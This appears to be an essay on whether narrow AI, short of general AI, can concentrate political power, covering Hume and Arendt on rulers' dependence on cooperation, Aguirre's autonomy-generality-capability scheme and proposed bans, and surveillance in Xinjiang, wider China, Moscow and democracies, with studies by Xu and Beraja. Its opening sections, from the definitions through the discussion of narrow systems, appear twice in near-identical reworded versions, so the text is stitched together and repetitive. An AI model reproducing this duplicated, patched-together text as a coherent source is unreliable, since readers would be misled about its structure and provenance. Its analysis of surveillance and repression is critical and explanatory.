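# Can Narrow AI Concentrate Power? Surveillance, Weapons, Markets and Propaganda without General AI

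## Power, narrow AI and two kinds of ban

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns to do one kind of task, such as matching faces, playing chess or trading shares. At many of these tasks it is already faster, cheaper and more accurate than people. Governments use narrow systems to watch populations and pick out targets in war. Companies use them to trade, set prices and decide what people see online. General AI is a system that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people can.

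Writers on the risks of AI have warned that it could give a handful of people lasting control over everyone else, and many of their scenarios involve general AI. Some want governments to ban general AI. How much a ban would protect people depends on how much power a state or firm could gain with narrow AI alone. Some think existing tools are enough for a lasting tyranny, while others think the extreme outcomes require machines that can replace nearly every kind of human worker.

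### What concentrated power means

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can check or remove them. A dictatorship can fit that description within one country. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an 80,000 Hours profile of the problem for people choosing careers, describes a worldwide version in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, power today is very unequal but still fairly spread out. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%. Hadshar pointed out that even a group that seized the most powerful government on Earth might still be far from controlling the world.

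Seizing power means gaining new control through a coup, conquest, or the dismantling of checks from within. Entrenchment means making existing power very hard to remove. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help people shift power, includes Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration, which adds the disempowerment of everyone else as a separate element. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a danger of each kind: AI could turn liberal democracies authoritarian, and it could make existing autocracies more stable.

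A tool can serve one of these purposes and be nearly useless for the other. A national camera network helps the government that runs it but does little for a colonel planning a coup, who doesn't control the cameras and may well get caught by them. A few hundred obedient armed machines might decide whether the coup succeeds, but they would be little help afterwards, when the colonel has to collect taxes, run ports and find opponents. So evidence that a tool gives its owner influence doesn't show that it makes tyranny permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who argues it does must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

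### Why even dictators need other people

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked how the few govern the many so easily when "Force is always on the side of the governed". He answered that rulers depend on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

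Hume argued that one man's bodily strength gives him little power, so any further power must rest on what other people believe, or on what each of them presumes the rest believe. Fear alone can't keep a tyrant in power, because nobody has reason to fear a tyrant whom nobody else obeys. His guards must first have another reason to obey. Hume thought they obey partly because they believe the ruler has a right to rule, and partly because they believe this government is as good for them as any other they could easily get. When the people with the weapons hold that second belief, he wrote, the government is very secure.

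Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse, defect or strike. This dependence on cooperation is the modern form of Hume's point, and it spreads power because everyone whose work the ruler needs has something to withhold. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders of any organization that large have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Governments have a similar reason to look after their citizens, as Hadshar observed in the 80,000 Hours profile. Healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less, with or without elections.

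The need for people to carry out orders also limits cruelty. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that present-day autocracies can be only so repressive because the people they depend on often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. The systems he fears most are far more capable than a face matcher, but simpler tools could also raise a related problem he described in democracies, where safeguards against turning the army or intelligence services on the population could fail if the tools need very few people to operate them.

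In 1967 sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. Counting everyone who stood aside makes these cases weaker evidence against the idea that rulers depend on many people. Singh, a scholar of coups whom Hadshar cites, treats a coup as a coordination game, in which the plotters win by keeping everybody else from coordinating against them. Other units may hold back because they fear bloodshed or can't tell what is going on until it is over. Replacing the ten soldiers in Ghana with a machine would have changed little, but an unarmed machine that kept the rest of the army confused for a day might help a plotter much more.

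In *On Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and its informers. The one possible exception she allowed was robot soldiers. With them, a ruler might not need armed followers, and one man with a push button could destroy whomever he pleased. Her original essay, *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), repeated a forecast that such machines would replace human soldiers "within a very few years", which was far too early. The nearest thing to her robot soldier is an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack.

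Roger Berkowitz took up her exception in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). Somebody has to build, program and maintain the drones, so no tyrant is fully self-sufficient. Berkowitz didn't find this very reassuring, because programmers and electricians can justify working for a violent state far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can.

All this suggests testing any AI system that a ruler or firm might use by asking which people it makes unnecessary and which it still needs. The number of people who remain matters, but so does whether they can see what their work is for, whether the ruler could easily replace them, and whether they could refuse together. In a police force, for example, a face matcher replaces the officers who used to compare photographs, so a walkout by them no longer matters. The force still needs technicians to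 keep the cameras working, someone to decide whose face goes on the list, and officers willing to make the arrest, however accurate the match.

### Narrow means few tasks, whatever the skill

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task, however good it is at that task. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explained that developers train such a system by choosing a numerical score for success at the task, then adjusting the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time in whichever direction improves the score. An image recogniser, for example, gives a probability to each possible label, and its score depends on how much probability goes to the right one. After a huge number of repetitions, the network can be very good. Aguirre thought that for nearly any well-defined task a person can do, engineers could probably write such a score and train a narrow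 system to do the task better than a human could.

Narrow AI systems are skilled at one task and little else. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it can only play chess. A face matcher takes two pictures and returns a number for how alike the faces are. It might do this better than every border guard and still be unable to write a letter or plan an arrest. Size is also a poor guide to what a system can do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

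Language models are harder to classify. Some people call them narrow because developers first train them to do one thing, predict text. Aguirre rejected this because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting model is surprisingly broad. I think that is right on the definition above.

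## Power, narrow AI and two kinds of ban

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns to do one kind of task, such as matching faces, playing chess or trading shares. It already does many such tasks better and far more cheaply than people do. Governments use narrow systems to watch populations and to pick out targets in war. Companies use them to trade, to set prices and to decide what people see online. General AI is a system that can do most kinds of human mental work at least as well as people.

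Writers on the risks of AI have warned that it could give a handful of people lasting control over everyone else. Many of their scenarios involve general AI, which some want governments to ban. How well a ban would protect against this depends on how much power a state or firm could gain with narrow AI alone. Some think existing tools are enough for a lasting tyranny, while others think the extreme outcomes require machines that can replace nearly every kind of human worker.

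### What concentrated power means

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can check or remove them. A dictatorship can fit that description inside one country. *Extreme power concentration* (Rose Hadshar, 2025), an 80,000 Hours problem profile for people choosing careers, is about a global version, in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, power today is very unequal but still fairly spread out. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%. Even a group that seized the most powerful government on Earth might still be far from controlling the world.

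Seizing power means gaining control one did not have, by a coup, by dismantling checks from within, or by conquest. Entrenchment means making power already held very hard to remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a danger of each kind: AI could turn liberal democracies authoritarian, and it could make existing autocracies more stable. Stead and Hobbs include the disempowerment of everyone else as a separate element in their definition of extreme concentration, which appears in *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help people shift power.

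A tool can be useful for seizing power and nearly useless for keeping it, or the reverse. A national camera network helps the government that runs it, but does little for a colonel planning a coup, who has to hide from the cameras. A few hundred obedient armed machines might be enough for the coup to succeed, but they would be little help afterwards with collecting taxes, running ports and finding opponents. So evidence that a tool gives its owner influence doesn't show that it makes tyranny permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who argues that it does must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

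### Why even dictators need other people

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked how the few govern the many so easily when "Force is always on the side of the governed". He answered that rulers depend on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

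Hume argued that one man's bodily strength reaches only a little way, so any power beyond it must rest on what other people believe, or on what each of them presumes the rest believe. Fear alone can't keep a ruler in power, because nobody has reason to fear a tyrant whom nobody else obeys. His guards must first have some other reason to obey him. Hume thought this was partly a sense that the ruler has a right to rule, and partly the belief that this government is as good for them as any other they could easily get. When the people with the weapons hold that second belief, he wrote, the government is very secure.

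Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse, defect or strike. This dependence on cooperation spreads power, because everyone whose work the ruler needs can withhold it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Hadshar observed that leaders of anything this large have to convince their staff that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable. Governments, even unelected ones, have a similar reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less.

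Relying on people also limits cruelty. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. The systems he fears most are far more capable than a face matcher, but his related point about democracies could apply to simpler tools too. He argued that democracies' safeguards against using the army or the intelligence services against the population might fail if the tools need very few people to operate them.

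Small groups have sometimes seized power without any AI. In 1967 sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. These cases fit the idea that rulers depend on many people better if one counts everyone who stood aside. Singh, a scholar of coups whom Hadshar cites, treats a coup as a coordination game, in which the plotters win by stopping everyone else from coordinating against them. Other units may hold back because they fear bloodshed, or because they can't tell what is happening until it is over. Replacing the ten soldiers in Ghana with a machine would probably have changed little. Plotters might gain much more from a machine that kept the rest of an army confused for a day, even if it used no weapons.

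The political thinker Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Violence* that no government has ever rested on violence alone, a passage Roger Berkowitz discussed in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and its informers. She thought robot soldiers might be an exception, because they could let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased without any armed followers. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, had repeated a forecast that such machines would replace human soldiers "within a very few years", which was badly wrong about the timing. The nearest thing to her robot soldier is an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack.

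Somebody has to build, program and maintain the machines, so no tyrant is fully self-sufficient. Berkowitz made this point about drones but didn't find it very reassuring, because programmers and electricians can justify working for a violent state far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can.

This suggests testing any AI system that a ruler or firm might use by asking which people it makes unnecessary and which it still needs. The number of people still needed matters, but so does whether they can see what their work is for, whether the ruler could easily replace them, and whether they could refuse together. A police force with a face matcher, for example, no longer needs officers to compare photographs, so a walkout by those officers no longer matters. It still needs technicians to keep the cameras working, someone to decide whose face goes on the list, and officers to make arrests,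 who can make even a perfect match useless by refusing.

### Narrow means few tasks, whatever the skill

A narrow system is an AI system built for one kind of task, however good it is at that task. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explained how developers build one. They choose a numerical score for success at the task, then repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a neural network in small steps that improve the score. An image recogniser, for example, gives each possible label a probability, and its score depends on the probability it gives the correct one. After a huge number of adjustments, the network can become very good at the task. Aguirre thought engineers could probably write such a score for nearly any well-defined task a person can do, and train a narrow system to do it better.

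A narrow AI system is skilled at its task and little else. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it can only play chess. A face matcher takes two pictures and returns a number for how alike the faces are. It might do this better than every border guard and still be unable to write a letter or plan an arrest. Computing power is a poor guide to skill. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

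Language models are harder to classify. Their developers begin by training them only to predict text, so some people call them narrow. Aguirre thought this misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting model is surprisingly broad. GPT-4 gained capabilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. But a general-purpose model can attempt most kinds of mental work and still do much of it badly, so it doesn't count as general AI until it reaches human level at most of it. Some narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, are also close to the boundary between narrow and general AI, because even the single task of driving safely requires a good deal of knowledge about the world.

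### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's essay is a case for what he calls closing the gates to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general. He thought "human-level AI" a poor description of the target, since people differ enormously in what they can do and AI is far ahead of them at some things while behind at others. So he split the idea into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and placed the most acute danger where all of them meet at a high level. An appendix sets out what counts as strong in each:

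| Property | What a strong system does | Examples | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Carries out long tasks or consequential actions without much human oversight | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Performs tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and learns new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

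(MuZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself several different games, and o3 is a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length.)

Aguirre argued that the combination of autonomy, generality and high capability matters because it makes human beings so effective and would let digital systems replace them wholesale. This fits the test of which people a system makes unnecessary. If a system lacks autonomy, somebody has to direct it and act on its output. If it lacks generality, somebody has to do the rest of the job. If it lacks high capability, the ruler still needs experts.

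"Tool AI" is Aguirre's name for AI that people can control and use as a tool, which he thinks can safely remain. The chapter *Engineering the future* lists the least worrying examples as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Systems that combine two of these properties (autonomy, generality and capability) are more useful and riskier. Tools can still be dangerous, and Aguirre compared Tool AI to a chainsaw and artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a pet tiger. In his view, people should make the key decisions, and if a system acts by itself, its makers should be able to estimate the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that estimate.

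### The AGI ban and the narrow-only rule

An AGI ban prohibits systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable, the combination that Aguirre's scheme marks as the danger zone. Aguirre's own proposal is more graduated. Developers of a system strong in two of these properties would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and release would require guarantees of control, including an off switch that nobody can remove. His outright ban is on models that use more than 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second when running, and it would last until an international agreement lifted it. He would also apply extra scrutiny to some dangerous uses, such as an expert virology system, even if the system is narrow and takes no action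 by itself.

Under an AGI ban, a general model stays legal if it lacks autonomy or high capability. That boundary may be hard to maintain. Aguirre conceded that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A narrow-only rule is stricter because it allows only single-task systems, which rules out all general-purpose language models, including weak ones that act only when prompted.

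These rules could have quite different effects on power concentration. Aguirre drew his line largely to prevent loss of control, and an obedient machine is safe in that respect. But for people living under a dictator, the danger depends on whom the machine obeys, and a censor or weapon that does exactly what its operator intends still counts as Tool AI. Aguirre was aware of this problem. He called closing the gates the first and most important step against concentration, but his list of harms from AGI in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* includes mass surveillance and manipulation, and he said existing AI systems are already causing many of the listed harms. For each harm, he asked whether general, autonomous and very capable AI would allow it "in a way or at a scale that would not otherwise be possible".

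Much of the difference between an AGI ban and a narrow-only rule comes from language models. A face matcher does one step of one job, while a general-purpose model can do part of the work of a censor, a tax clerk and a speechwriter without new training for each, even if it acts only when an official tells it to. An AGI ban could therefore still let a ruler replace much of the office staff. Under a narrow-only rule, the ruler would have to find data, define a score and train a separate system for every task, then employ people to carry results from one system to the next.

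Combining narrow systems would recover some of that breadth. Aguirre recommends composite systems, in which several limited components work together under human supervision and only the whole is both general and highly capable. A security ministry could also build one, with its own officials as the supervisors. If regulators enforced a narrow-only rule by inspecting systems one at a time, every component would pass.

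## Surveillance: finding opponents before they organise

A government can crush a protest or prevent it. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies the Chinese Communist Party, calls the second approach preventive repression. He told Kuo in *‘The Sentinel State’*, an interview in The Diplomat, that crushing protests is costly and may not save a dictatorship, because the army may not carry out its orders. Preventive repression relies on intelligence, surveillance and intimidation. If it works, the ruler rarely has to rely on soldiers to fire on a crowd. Police still have to obey, but an order to question one organiser at home is much easier to follow.

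### From a camera to an arrest

It takes several steps to get from a camera image of a face to an arrest. Sensors and officials collect records. Software identifies the person in each record by their face, number plate or phone, and a database combines that person's records into one file. Another program scores the file or checks it against a set of rules. If the result is suspicious enough, the program alerts an officer, who acts on it.

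The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the phone app that connects officers to the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they learned what the app prompted officers to collect and investigate, but much less about how the central system used the data.

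According to procurement documents, the platform takes in data from cameras (some with face recognition), devices that detect nearby phones and computers, checkpoints, and the entry systems of schools and housing compounds. It also seems to draw on records of parcel deliveries, electricity use and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card to buy fuel. People collect much of the rest. Officials use the app to enter details as small as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 employees of government agencies, state firms and public institutions to visit homes and watch the people living there.

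National identity numbers link these records. Some checkpoints also collect identifying codes from the phones of people walking through, who think they are only showing a card or their face. The police can then track the phone as well as the person.

AI helped the police recognise people, but much of the platform seemed to use simple if-then rules to decide who was suspicious. One rule called for an investigation if the person buying petrol wasn't the car's registered owner. Other triggers included a phone that had gone silent, unusually high electricity use, too long a stay abroad, and a relative with a new phone number. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of person to single out for special attention. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six government and police AI systems, also concludes that simple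 rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined detentions in Xinjiang.

An alert then gave an officer a task. When electricity use was unusual, the app gave the officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer visited, chose an explanation from a menu (new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, no explanation) and said whether the police should investigate further. Checkpoint alerts could tell officers to collect information, hold someone for questioning or make an immediate arrest.

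One woman whose daughter lived abroad told the police over the phone that she had used her number for 11 years. They accused her of lying and said it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally hung up, then bought a new SIM card with her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call the daughter. The platform looked for mismatches between a phone and its registered owner, among other things.

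### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Xinjiang is the extreme case, but local governments across China have bought similar equipment. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, found that surveillance procurement notices rose by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, and that at least a third of all counties bought something in 2019 alone. But it concluded from some 76,000 notices and their supporting documents that the systems were at best partly coordinated and that nobody could be sure how well they worked.

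*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND Corporation report (Mei, 2026), found that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on AI for internal security, and warned that this might create new vulnerabilities while removing old ones. The state has also added language models to its surveillance, according to *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, The Strategist's summary of *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026 Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across SmartView, a camera network that dates from 2024. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports the police's statements that an officer would review everything the software flagged, that they would keep personal data for six months at most, and that the software would free officers for other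 work.

Claims about the results of AI surveillance need more care. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the official magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of growing safety in China, where criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025. The fall doesn't show that AI was the cause, since policing, the economy and the way officials record crime can all change in the same year. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation. But an innocent person who is frightened can also have a racing pulse.

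Democracies use some of the same tools. Sania and colleagues, who gathered most of their material in summer 2025, counted 13 British police forces using vans with live face recognition. In the United States, number-plate cameras from the private company Flock Safety operate in over 6,000 cities. Police who search Flock's data must record a reason, but investigators found these were often too vague to audit.

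A system that looks harmless can be repurposed for surveillance, as happened in Moscow. The city introduced Sfera as a way for metro passengers to pay with their faces, but by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents over protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before public holidays, when no protest had begun. Little of the chain described above had to be new, because the cameras were already in the stations and the police only needed a list of faces.

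Sania and colleagues argued that authoritarian uses of AI don't depend on highly capable models, and that the features that support these uses also appear in democracies. They looked for features that help repression and left the ones that restrain it for later work, so their comparison can't be used to judge how close London is to Moscow. Restraint does appear in one of their cases, where Amsterdam dismantled its welfare fraud detection system after audits found bias. Flock's network has a different kind of protection, because thousands of police forces, businesses and residents' associations control separate parts of it. An elected leader trying to dismantle democratic checks would have to bring those parts together, which may not be very hard, because informal sharing agreements have already given federal agencies a way around some state laws.

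### Half a million false alarms

A list of faces is useful only if the police know who to put on it. Finding unknown opponents is harder, mainly because they are rare. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 5,000 of whom organise opposition. Once a year, a program scores every adult, and it flags 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Each alert takes an officer ten hours to check, and a full-time officer works about 1,800 hours a year.

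| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers flagged | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Organisers missed | 250 | 250 |
| Other people flagged | 499,950 | about 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 49% |
| Officer-hours | about 5 million | about 97,500 |
| Full-time officers needed | about 2,800 | about 54 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 99 in every 100 alerts point to the wrong person, even though the program sounds accurate. Finding the last 250 organisers would add little to the workload, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce it about fiftyfold.

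A program for spotting dissidents may not be able to match that lower rate from a good face matcher. Developers can check whether two photographs show the same person, so they can train a face matcher on millions of examples, but nobody has a reliable list of secret organisers. The known examples are mostly people the police have already caught, and those still free may change their habits once they learn what gets people arrested.

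A state might have enough police to check the alerts from even the worse program. In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), Pei estimated that China has about 2 million uniformed police for its 1.4 billion people. At that ratio, a country with 50 million adults would have at least 70,000 officers, and checking the alerts would occupy about 4% of them. It would take much more police time if the program ran every week and flagged different innocent people each time.

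A harsh ruler can also skip the checking. Mistakes then mostly harm the person arrested, who may have no court to appeal to. In Xinjiang, officials wrote in documents that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million people in political education camps, where detainees had no right to a lawyer. A million would be about one in thirteen of the region's Turkic Muslims, a far larger share than the 1% in the example.

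Mass arrests on such a list could still frighten people out of organising. In the example, an organiser has a 95% chance of arrest and anyone else has a 1% chance, so staying out of politics is much safer even though nearly everyone arrested is innocent. This difference in risk is what deters people, while the share of correct alerts determines how much work the police waste.

That difference can shrink if the ruler arrests too widely, because people who expect to go to jail anyway have less to lose by joining a revolt. According to research reviewed in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), indiscriminate repression can lead to foreign sanctions, lower productivity, a popular backlash and splits within the elite. Indiscriminate repression also deters people less effectively than targeted repression. Even in Xinjiang the authorities graded their restrictions, confining some people to camps,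 some to their homes and some to their registered districts, partly because the economy needed most workers to move around. One man released from detention kept setting off alarms in public places, so the police advised him to stay at home, where he spent weeks.

### Repression in place of concessions

Xu's own theory is about how dictators respond to better surveillance. Dictators face a few radical opponents and many moderate ones, and find it hard to tell them apart because people hide their opinions when honesty is dangerous. A large protest needs both groups. Without good information, the safest policy is to spend on things everybody wants, such as welfare and public services. This doesn't win over the radicals, but it keeps enough moderates from joining a protest.

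Once the police can identify the radicals, arresting them becomes cheaper than satisfying everyone else. The moderates are still unhappy, but they have fewer people to organise them. Xu therefore predicted that when the chance of finding radicals gets high enough, a dictator will switch from general benefits to targeted arrests. Better surveillance would then weaken the incentive Hadshar described for rulers to look after their citizens, and even people who are never arrested could end up worse off.

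To test the theory, Xu used China's Golden Shield Project, which reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures (areas that each contain several counties) had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how county spending changed in the two groups. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more where the system was complete, depending on the statistical method.

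Welfare spending still grew in counties with the completed system, but by about 31 million yuan less than elsewhere, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Agricultural spending also lagged behind other counties. Xu calculated that the total shortfall in benefits was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so security spending couldn't account for all of it.

The second phase added street cameras. The average county arrested 0.13 political activists a year, and counties that piloted the cameras arrested about 0.1 more. That increase nearly doubled the rate, but it amounted to only one more recorded prisoner a year for every ten counties. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggested that the police might already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but couldn't tell which.

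Xu's results are good evidence that better records change how a government treats its people, though most of what Xu measured was hardly AI. Police can stop a petitioner at a station with a ticket database and a list of names. Face recognition lets them do the same to people who haven't bought a ticket or shown an identity card.

### Protests, weather and face recognition

It is hard to measure whether AI itself prevents unrest because police buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most face recognition could have the most protests even if it worked very well. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses weather data to get around part of this problem.

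"AI-tocracy" draws on 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between public security bodies and firms that make face-recognition software. Police in a prefecture bought more from these firms in the quarter after local unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures typically vary) led to an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

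Weather affects whether people protest, and the police can't control it. The researchers took 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They also factored in whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, since good weather does little if nobody has a reason to protest. They then compared prefectures that had already bought a lot of police AI with prefectures that had bought little, under similar protest-friendly conditions.

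In the baseline estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in places with average police AI. Each additional standard deviation of police AI reduced that effect by 0.23, or about a quarter. The reduction was statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence that the true figure isn't zero. With all the controls for local income, population and government revenue, the estimates became 0.95 and 0.27, and the reduction was significant at the stricter 5% level.

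Further checks support the result. Face recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, so the reduction probably isn't just a sign of well-run, modern local government. Prefectures with more past unrest didn't respond differently to the weather. High-resolution cameras had no measurable effect on their own, but combining them with police AI cut the weather effect of 0.91 by 0.57, more than AI alone did. The same regression also linked larger holdings of both to more unrest in average weather, by about 0.25, which could be because police buy them after unrest. Because of this link, the study is stronger evidence that AI dampens sudden surges of protest than of how much unrest it prevents in total.

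Unlike the weather, the amount of AI was within people's control, and a prefecture that bought more face recognition may also have tightened control in other ways that the researchers couldn't see. They also counted contracts, which can range from a small upgrade to the system covering 30 million people that one police department in Heilongjiang ordered.

The staffing result is the most relevant to how much a ruler depends on other people's cooperation. A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. Software had apparently replaced some patrol officers, while departments still needed people to interpret its output. Slower hiring doesn't necessarily mean a smaller force, though, and the study didn't show that any department could do without patrols.

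The purchases also helped the industry. In the two years after their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, firms produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues concluded that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, which would help entrench a government by funding the next generation of its tools. They credited AI with part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, but explicitly declined to attribute the country's political stability mainly to it.

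Their contract data stop in 2019 and their unrest data in 2020, before the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns and before the latest systems. Later studies have looked at somewhat different questions. In experiments described in a notice for a talk by Xu (Rutgers, *China Calendar*, 2022), both digital and human surveillance deterred political participation. Xu argued that because digital surveillance is less intrusive, governments can expand it without much resistance. Chen and Zhan argued in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. If fear of protesting fades in the same way, a government would have to keep making arrests to maintain it.

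### The people behind the cameras

Pei thinks Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation, which talk of cameras and algorithms misses. In his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he used yearbooks and gazettes that local governments publish to estimate how many people do the watching. He concluded in the China Leadership Monitor interview that technology has made the system much stronger but has too many blind spots to replace labour and organisation.

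The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6% of the population. The same proportion in China would be more than 8 million, but Pei estimated that the country's main domestic security agency has only about 100,000. He attributed the difference mostly to the party rather than to computers. Party members in universities, state firms and neighbourhood committees can watch people as part of their ordinary work, and they also recruit informants, mostly unpaid. Pei estimated that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people belong to the most common category of informant, not counting spies the police recruit directly.

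Two official blacklists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Local officials and informants have to check in person where many of them are. Around sensitive dates, such as the national legislature's annual session, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. This surveillance takes far more people than a small team of technicians.

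Pei also told Rachel Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that the technology is fairly easy to defeat. A mask or hat can confuse a face matcher, and aluminium foil stops a phone from giving away its location. An informant is harder to avoid, because people don't know which colleague it is. Combining sensors makes evasion riskier than Pei's examples suggest. In Xinjiang, a phone that went offline could itself trigger an alert, but an officer then had to visit and ask why, so catching evasion took more police labour.

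A bigger weakness, in Pei's view, is that the system tracks known threats and can't predict unknown ones. The lockdown protests of 2022 took Beijing by surprise. They began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions. Olivia Cheung, reviewing *The Sentinel State* for *Pacific Affairs*, pointed out that the party had just expanded its grid system, which divides neighbourhoods into units of about 1,000 people, to cover every home in the country. Surveillance had probably detected plenty of anger about the lockdowns, but a blacklist is of limited use against protesters who weren't already on it.

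Pei thought the system could be overwhelmed if the share of the population causing trouble rose from 1% to 2%. Greater accuracy would not help, because these alerts would be correct. The government would need more people to act on them when a weak economy had probably left it with less money. Local governments pay about 85% of domestic security costs, and the cameras need regular cleaning. Pei expected the party to resort to harsher repression in that case, and considered insiders the only plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule.

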